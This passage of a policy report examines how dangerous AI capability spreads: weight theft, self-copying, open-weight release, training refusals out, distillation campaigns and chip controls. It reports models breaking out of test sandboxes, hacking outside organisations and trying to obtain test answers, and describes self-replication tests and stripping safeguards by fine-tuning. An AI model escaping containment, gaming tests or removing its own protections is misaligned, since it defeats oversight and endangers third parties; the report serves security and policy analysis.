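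Those figures come from open models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, and they may not hold for much larger ones. The paper also gives the rate of false alarms as below 1 per cent in one place and as 0.01 per cent in another. If the rate applies to whole answers, a service that sends a million answers a day would get up to 10,000 false alarms a day at the first rate and 100 at the second. The method depends on the checking computer being secure, and it only covers data that leaves in the model's answers, so it would not stop an insider from copying the weights to a drive.

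### Could a model copy itself out?

Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself as a kind of insider. They expect defences against states to cover much of the problem, but their first draft includes nothing designed specifically for it. To escape, the model would have to gain access to its own weights, get them past the outbound controls and find chips elsewhere to run on. The first step is difficult because a model normally can't read the file it runs on, just as a person can't list the connections between their own neurons.

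In 2025, AISI tested many of the necessary skills separately with a set of tests called RepliBench. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent computing power and copy weights out of systems with simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat. It later reported that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but the tests were simplified and it thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the results are more useful for identifying obstacles than for judging what current models can do.

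According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, with their protections removed. The models were loose for several days before OpenAI realised. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations from supposedly sealed environments, beginning in April.

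The Center for AI Safety reports that the OpenAI models were trying to steal the answers to a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the models seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. They also compromised the data of another company's customer. The Center for AI Safety's account mentions no theft of weights from Hugging Face or the developers.

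A model can attack other computers by sending commands over the network while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can stop the model by switching those servers off. These escapes were serious security failures, but they did not give anyone else a copy of a model.

A model that can break out of a test environment and into other companies' systems matters for weight security in two ways. First, it might be able to attack the systems that protect its own weights. Second, commands take up very little bandwidth, so a limit on outgoing data strict enough to stop a terabyte file would not stop a model from hacking other computers. Developers therefore need to monitor what models do as well as how much data they send.

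OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running model after it acted in ways that earlier tests had not predicted. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Such monitoring could also help protect weights, because Thiergart and colleagues warn that current chips cannot stop someone who extracts data by combining operations that are each allowed.

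### Sales, licences and government orders

A holder can also transfer its weights openly. It might license a model to a customer to run on the customer's own machines, or another company might buy the holder. The actor needs money and a plausible business, and it may leave contracts, payments and company records that investigators can check. Nevo and colleagues recommend that holders at SL4 vet their investors, since an investor may influence who gets access.

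A government can use its legal powers to order a company to hand over a model's weights. The company's own staff then make the copy, so its alarms and limits on outbound data don't help. The order may also forbid them to tell anyone, and outsiders might learn of the transfer only from a whistleblower or from signs that the government has started to use the model. Nevo and colleagues' assessment of state attackers mostly assumes that a foreign government is trying to steal the weights in secret. They do warn that security is much harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of domestic cyber or physical operations.

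Export law gives a government some control over transfers abroad. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required companies to get a licence before exporting the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule made exceptions for open weights and for some companies and destinations. In May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, the department announced it would withdraw the rule and issue a replacement later.

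A licensing rule of this kind would do little to prevent theft, because thieves would not apply for a licence. It could help with lawful transfers, because officials would learn of a planned export before it happened and could refuse it or require better security. These transfers include a developer sending weights to a data centre abroad, where the developer may depend on another company to protect them.

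## What happens once weights are published?

An actor can download a published model without breaking into a developer's systems, bribing an employee or buying a company. Publication meets one of the endpoint's four conditions, holding the weights, for everybody at once. The actor still needs hardware, a way past the model's protections and a user with enough skill.

In the invented example of the theft route, the actor had about a 2.5 per cent chance of success. If the weights are free to download, the actor only has to meet the other three conditions, and the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 22 per cent. A government that could have stolen the model anyway gains much less than this, and actors who had no realistic way of stealing it gain the most.

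Inspectors also lose the chance to detect a weapons project when an actor obtains the weights. Companies, students and researchers download models every day, so a download is not evidence of such a project. In the nuclear model, the non-detection probability β for this step would be close to 1, and inspectors would have to detect the project at a later step.

### Hardware, protections and skill

The largest published models are hard to run at home. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* puts the file at about 1.4 terabytes in a compressed format of roughly four bits per weight. Just holding it in memory would take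 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, which would cost about $540,000 at the $30,000 per chip assumed earlier.

But an actor can rent chips or pay a company that already hosts the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt at The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. For two Chinese open models, AISI estimated the cost at $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The hardware needed for a given capability also shrinks over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

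Published weights come without the filters, logs and account checks used with a closed model. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but further training can undo them.

A model acquires most of its knowledge in the main training run, including whatever its training text contained about dangerous subjects. The fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse mostly changes which requests it answers and leaves that knowledge in place. A new holder of the weights can train the model further, with refusals counted as errors. This takes very little computation because the knowledge is already there. Gomes cites a 2025 AISI finding that such training can take minutes.

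For some recent models, even this may be unnecessary. AISI found that protections barely impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that K3's protections did not stop it from attempting to attack simulated systems.

Lack of skill is the obstacle that publishing weights does least to remove. Nearly all the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial failed at the core tasks even with a model's help. Cyberattacks are different because a model that can carry out the steps by itself replaces some of the user's skill. K3 took over an entire simulated network in one of ten runs, though nobody was defending the network.

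### The decision to release

According to AISI, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to fix the model's safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model, because people can keep and share their copies.

A licence gives the developer some legal control, but only over users who care about the law. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires companies that sell access to AI models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. That may protect Moonshot's income, but a criminal group would ignore it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments can still use export controls after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

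The decision to release is therefore the last point at which anyone controls every copy of the weights, and developers have begun to offer models as hosted services first. K3 was available as a hosted service for about eleven days before its weights were released, and UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment four days before the release. Moonshot released the weights even though the testers had found K3's protections weak. The testers had also found K3 much less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed models, which could be a reason to consider publication tolerable.

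Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's protections and gave selected security partners access. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Two weeks is enough time to find some problems, but hardly enough for owners of vulnerable software around the world to fix it.

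### How far behind are open models?

Most estimates put the best open models three to ten months behind the closed ones, though the estimates measure different things. Publication would matter much less if the lag were years.

Epoch AI found that the best open model lagged the best model of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, measured on an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day, its researchers looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The rule was generous, because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When the researchers required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the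 same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

AISI measured only cyber capability. On its short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro like one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier when released, so V4-Pro's lag on that test was longer than the headline range of four to seven months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* gives another estimate, from Lyptus Research, which compared models by how long their tasks would take a human.

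| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Cyber tests of open models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
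| Epoch AI | Cyber index, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures probably make open models look closer than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but adds that open models' private results may be too low because outside hosts may run the models badly. Epoch AI also leaves out unreleased closed models. Independent measurement matters because a developer's own claims can give a different picture. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one public cyber test, but Epoch AI's broader cyber index later put it level with closed models from half a year earlier.

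AISI warns that its cyber results do not support inferences about other abilities, so an analyst can't use the lag of four to seven months for biology. The lag may also change when closed models improve suddenly. AISI measured it against models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, and it does not claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly.

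In an early check, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated network, roughly what AISI had reported for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. By that measure, the published weights were almost six months behind. K3 completed the takeover once, only about three months after AISI reported the first complete takeover by any model. But in a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 never reached the most serious outcome in 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models reached it in 20 on average. The lag on that test could not yet be measured because K3 had not caught up.

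### Waiting as a route

If open developers keep publishing, an actor can get a closed model's capability by waiting until a downloadable model has it too. If open models lag closed ones by less than a year, almost any actor with the hardware and skill would have a plausible path to whatever a closed model can do now, by the IAEA's five-year standard for nuclear paths.

The lag also limits what a thief gains, because stealing the weights brings the capability forward by at most *L*. A group that wants to make a weapon but doesn't mind when has little reason to attempt a costly theft, and a shorter lag should reduce its incentive further. A state that wants to get into its rivals' networks before they fix a particular flaw has much more reason to steal.

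For defenders, *L* is the time they have to make repairs before the capability is downloadable. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that because of progress in open models, the dispute over who may use Mythos no longer matters much. That is too strong unless defenders fail to use the months that restricted access gives them, in which case it is a fair warning. Repairs can also help attackers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received them.

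A lag of a few months helps much less in biology, where defences take longer to prepare.

All of this depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to publish weights, which they have commercial reasons to do. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own chips, which could spread K3 much further than Moonshot could alone.

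The Chinese government could still stop developers from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping endorsed openness in July but also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. In the autumn, the government released draft export controls for comment. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws. If the two or three leading open developers stopped publishing, the lag would start to grow immediately, and past averages could not be used to predict how far.

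### Can a developer make a model safe to publish?

Before publishing a model's weights, the developer needs to know what the model could do after a capable adversary has modified it. Testing only the unmodified model is not enough, because users can change it after publication.

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an opponent could make them. They trained the larger model not to refuse requests, then made it as capable as they could in biology (with web browsing) and cyberattacks. The altered model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its High level of danger in both fields. In biology, it was good at long written questions but fell far short of experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Other open models already scored at or near its level on most of the tests, and OpenAI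 concluded that publishing might add slightly to biological risk without advancing the frontier much.

This is a better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and recording its refusals. But it only shows what OpenAI's staff could achieve at the time, and training methods and tools keep improving after the weights are published. For example, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and attributed all the gains to further training. Someone with the same methods and computing power could perhaps have made similar gains from the weights Z.ai had already published.

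Comparing a new model with other open models can also let capabilities pass any threshold through a series of small steps. If each developer may publish a model slightly more capable than the best one available, no single release will look like the cause. To avoid that, a developer would have to combine the comparison with an absolute limit on capability.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the total training computation. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as others on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back in, using up to 10,000 steps and 300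 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted this, and by the researchers' measure did more than ten times better than existing protections added after the main training run.

That is the most encouraging result so far, because there is no hidden knowledge for a little retraining to release. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. The tests also mostly measured knowledge rather than help with laboratory work, and the models were small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and a much more capable model might work out some of what the filter removed, or learn it faster from a few documents. Filtering also cannot change a model that has already been trained and published.

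Moonshot tried something similar at full scale in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. On Moonshot's own cyber test, the model scored 81.0 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the measures. The filtered version failed twice as often but still did better than its predecessor. It may have kept most of its hacking ability because attacking software draws heavily on general coding skill, which Moonshot deliberately preserved. Biological knowledge is probably easier to separate from the rest of what a model learns.

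Nobody had independently verified Moonshot's figures. They also compare the two versions as the company trained them, so they do not show how quickly someone could restore the missing ability with further training. O'Brien and colleagues studied that question in small models, but no public test from 2026 appears to answer it for a frontier model.

### The case for publishing

Outsiders can study a published model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires the weights. Researchers can also repeat a test on exactly the same model years later, whereas the developer of a closed model can change or withdraw it.

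Published models also help defenders. Axios reports that in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading US models, but their protections blocked the requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Z.ai also claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, especially old systems that get little attention. But attackers can use the same models to look for flaws, and an organisation that neglects its software may be slow to install a fix even after someone finds the flaw.

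Published weights can also make countries less dependent on foreign AI providers. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those had regions with AI chips. For most other governments, the realistic alternative to a published model is a foreign provider that sees their data and can cut them off. A published model can run privately, and users can adapt it to their own language or institutions. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* makes a related argument about power at home, that government restrictions on open models would harm innovation and liberty more than the models harm security.

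Many companies agree at least in part. An open letter of 24 July urged the US government not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models, and Digital Trends reports that its supporters grew from 25 to 50 within a day. OpenAI and Google signed it, but Anthropic and Amazon did not. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three weeks after the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably make the threat grow much faster. A company can oppose broad restrictions and still think that a particular model should stay closed.

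Gomes also argues that restriction can backfire. If governments limit access without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, where oversight is weaker. His evidence is indirect. It includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show people evading controls, but not to get help with weapons.

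For ordinary users, it matters a good deal whether the available model comes from a careful developer. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says independent tests found Chinese models much easier to manipulate than American ones. It recommends that US developers publish capable models on a regular schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations, and in return get legal protection to cooperate on security. But a determined attacker can train refusals out of either country's models, so a more careful developer protects against that attacker only if it left the dangerous ability out of the model or decided not to publish it.

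### What would settle the argument?

The main argument against publishing weights is that it can't be undone. A developer that waits can still publish next year, although the public loses whatever good the model would have done meanwhile. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, and even with a good testing record, the risk builds up as more models are published. Suppose developers publish ten strong models a year and each has a 2 per cent chance of a dangerous ability that the tests missed. After five years, the chance of at least one such release would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the chances as independent, which they are not for similar models.

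How much this matters depends first on what people can already download. If an equally capable model is available, keeping another one closed prevents little, and the arguments about independence and careful sources are strong. They are much weaker for a model that would be the first in the world to pass a threshold. Restricting that model delays everyone, and the length of the delay depends on how soon another developer would publish an equivalent.

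It also matters whether the effects of filtering last in large models. If well-resourced outside teams tried and failed to restore the missing abilities, developers could publish models that were useful for most purposes but poor at helping with weapons. But if a few days of training restored those abilities, developers would have to base the release decision on what the unfiltered model could do.

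For cyber capability, the most useful evidence would compare how quickly organisations repair the flaws that open models find with how quickly attackers exploit them. A six-month lag gives little protection to a country where hospitals take a year to install a fix. For biology, someone would first have to measure the lag with tests that reflect laboratory work, then compare it with the time needed to prepare vaccines, screening and protective equipment.

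## How could an actor build an equivalent model?

An actor that can neither steal nor download a dangerous model may still be able to make one. It can train a model from scratch or distil a stronger model, which means training a weaker model on the stronger one's outputs. The new model only has to pass the capability threshold for the weapon the actor has in mind, so it can be worse than existing models in other respects.

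### What training from scratch takes

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's records to pass 10²⁶ operations. On current trends, about 30 models will have passed that threshold by the start of 2027.

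The equipment needed for a training run can be roughly estimated from the number of operations. Suppose a data-centre chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and averages 40 per cent of that during a long run. In 100 days it completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips. Buying them at $30,000 each would cost about $870 million, while renting them for 100 days at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. A run the size of Grok 4's would need five times as many chips to finish in the same time.

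Developers also spend heavily on experiments before the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares the cost of training released models with the spending disclosed by two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The final runs accounted for less than half of their research computing. An actor that copies a published method can skip many of these experiments, though it will probably need to run some of its own to get the method working.

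Training data has become harder to copy. Developers have used up most of the text on the internet, according to the Hindustan Times article *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, and increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training program rewards successful attempts. American developers now use more than half their computing resources for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. An independent developer therefore needs many tasks with answers that a program can check, as well as text.

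The actor also needs staff. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government that recruited the best of them for a secret project might have trouble hiding it. Researchers probably don't need to be as exceptional to reproduce a capability that someone else reached a year earlier, because they already know it is possible and often know roughly how it was done.

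### How fast does the cost fall?

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *r* each year, a run that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

operations after *t* years. With a threefold yearly fall, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, after three years. The table compares this with faster rates, using the same chip throughout.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after three years | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
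|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 190 kW |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | One, for two weeks | 1.4 kW |

After three years, a medium-sized company could afford the run at the threefold rate, and a well-funded criminal group could afford it at the sixfold rate. Better chips would reduce the cost further.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study that found that the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.83 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives a range of two to six. The estimates Barnett collected go up to 60.

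The answer depends partly on how researchers define a fixed capability. The 2024 study looked at how well models predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They assumed that a model with capability C scores

σ(α(C − D))

on a test of difficulty D, where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α sets how steep it is. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests put all the models on one scale, including models that had never taken the same test. Researchers can then compare the training compute of equally capable models from different years. By this method, efficiency improved faster than earlier studies had estimated, though Ho and colleagues consider the results broadly consistent.

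Later stages of training also improve test scores, which may explain some of the difference, and distillation may explain more of it. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can score well for its size, but the usual count of its training operations leaves out the computation that went into the stronger model. The high score therefore looks like a gain in efficiency, but an actor without a stronger model could not reproduce it.

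The sixtyfold rate is hard to believe as a three-year forecast. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-2 in 2019 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, so the last row of the table would mean an actor could match a recent frontier model with a quarter of GPT-2's compute. Rates that high probably apply only to short periods or particular tests.

Even the lower rates may be too high for a small actor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers evidence that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes that save more compute in larger runs. These were the move from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Compute budgets grew about fourfold a year over this period, so some of what looked like steady progress in methods may have come from using the same methods at a larger scale. An actor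 with 130 chips would then gain less from them than a company with 100,000.

None of these studies measured weapons-relevant capability. The compute needed to help someone through a laboratory protocol could fall faster or slower than the compute needed to predict text.

### Are chips still an obstacle?

Chips are a constraint for companies trying to reach the frontier. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950-series chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Huawei expected to make 750,000 chips that year for all its Chinese AI customers. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now.

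The account is second-hand, and an executive may prefer telling investors about a chip shortage to admitting his own mistakes. But other evidence also points to a large gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

A shortage matters less to an actor seeking a fixed capability than to a company competing for first place. Liang could get 8 per cent of the chips he wanted. If efficiency improves threefold a year, then in about 2.3 years 16,000 chips will be able to do what 200,000 do now. If it improves sixfold a year, that will take about 1.4 years. The frontier will have moved on by then, so DeepSeek would still be behind its American rivals. But if a model at today's frontier is already dangerous enough for the actor's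 purpose, the shortage only delays the actor by about two years.

Companies can also get around the limits. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said that Moonshot almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. A company barred from importing a chip may currently be able to rent the same chip abroad. Smuggling and remote access would need different remedies, and Transformer describes a bill before Congress for each. One would require advanced chips to verify their location, which is meant to catch smuggling, and the other would stop Chinese companies from using American cloud computing. On 16 November the US government announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

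Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved about 5,300 chips. On the assumptions above, an actor with that many chips could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about 110 days.

An actor who wants to rent compute has many possible suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. The rest belongs to or serves many other organisations, so a government that watched only the famous developers would miss much of the world's AI compute.

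### What distillation takes

To distil a stronger model, an actor needs a base model to improve, a large collection of the stronger model's answers, and enough computing power to train on them. It can download the base model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, calls the stronger model the "teacher" and describes distillation as a cost-effective way to transfer skills. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions for customers, but disputes arise when someone covertly distils a competitor's model.

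The training takes much less computation than building the base model. Suppose an actor collects 190 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 1.9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Training a base model of 100 billion weights on them takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.9 × 10¹¹, or about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. That is around 2 per cent of the 6 × 10²⁴ operations used to build such a model in the earlier example, and 33 chips could do it in 100 days. At an assumed $20 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $4 million. Answers to long programming tasks can be far longer than 1,000 tokens, so a real campaign could cost much more.

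The savings come from work the teacher has already done. In reinforcement learning, a model may make thousands of failed attempts before it finds a good way to solve a hard problem, but the student trains only on the successful solution. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

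Much smaller collections can also be useful. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that this practice, called distillation, had spread from universities to industry. It also reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips, and that it works better for preserving selected skills in a smaller model.

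Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models, because distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the leaders but was unlikely to let ByteDance overtake them. That is a good reason for a company that wants to lead the industry, but someone building a weapon doesn't need to overtake anyone if the teacher model is well above the threshold and the relevant skill is among those that transfer.

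A model trained on another model's answers mostly doesn't inherit its protections. It learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data includes refusals, and anyone who collects the answers can leave those out.

### The campaigns against American developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

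OpenAI and Google reported similar activity that month. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, mentions an attack involving 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini.

Anthropic later reported much larger figures. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
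| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million. The periods differ too much in length to rank the companies by their totals. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but DeepSeek averaged over 860,000 exchanges a day, about half Alibaba's rate.

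The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in a joint advisory the same month. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also say DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it excludes the true cost of data obtained this way.

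Some details in the advisory are odd. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to use. These details are a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about which model trained which, but they don't refute its main accusation.

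The Chinese government rejects the charge. The White House made a similar accusation in April, in a memo described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Chinese officials seem to have been less absolute in private. A US official told Reuters that at meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

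### Did dangerous abilities pass over?

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the harvested answers improved the companies' models. To measure that, someone would have to train the same base model with and without the answers and test both versions. Only the companies could do this with the real data, and none has published such a comparison.

Outside estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers differ widely. A US official told Reuters that the government believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and model design. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag of about three to six months could almost double without distillation.

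*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy institute SCSP, points out that test scores can't show how much of a model's improvement came from distillation and how much from the developer's own work. It also cautions that nobody has independently verified the companies' counts. Anthropic can see its own traffic better than anyone else, but it competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines.

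The evidence on weapons-relevant capability is even thinner. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. A gain in general reasoning could plausibly have that effect, but the company gives no figures. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that part of a protected frontier model's ability in hazardous chemistry, though less than half of its advantage, could pass to an open model. The experiment supports the possibility of such a transfer but does not show what happened in any of the reported campaigns.

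Z.ai's distillation campaign comes closest to producing a weapon. Anthropic reports that Z.ai targeted the cyber abilities of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. Anthropic's protections on Fable hindered this, so Z.ai's employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker protections. Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's gains to further training, but nobody outside the company can say how much of that training used American models' answers. The episode suggests that strong protections on one hosted model do little to prevent distillation if a rival's equally capable model has weak ones.

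### What could an outsider notice?

Training from scratch leaves physical traces. Chipmakers know who bought their chips, utilities know who draws 40 megawatts, and analysts can estimate the capacity of a large data centre from outside, as Epoch AI did for Horinger. More efficient training makes these traces harder to detect. If efficiency tripled every year for three years, the same run would draw 1.5 megawatts, which would be hard to notice on an industrial estate. Rented chips are even less visible, since the chipmaker's records show the cloud company as the buyer and the actor is one of its thousands of customers. The cloud company may notice the run, but a lawful AI business would rent the same chips in the same way.

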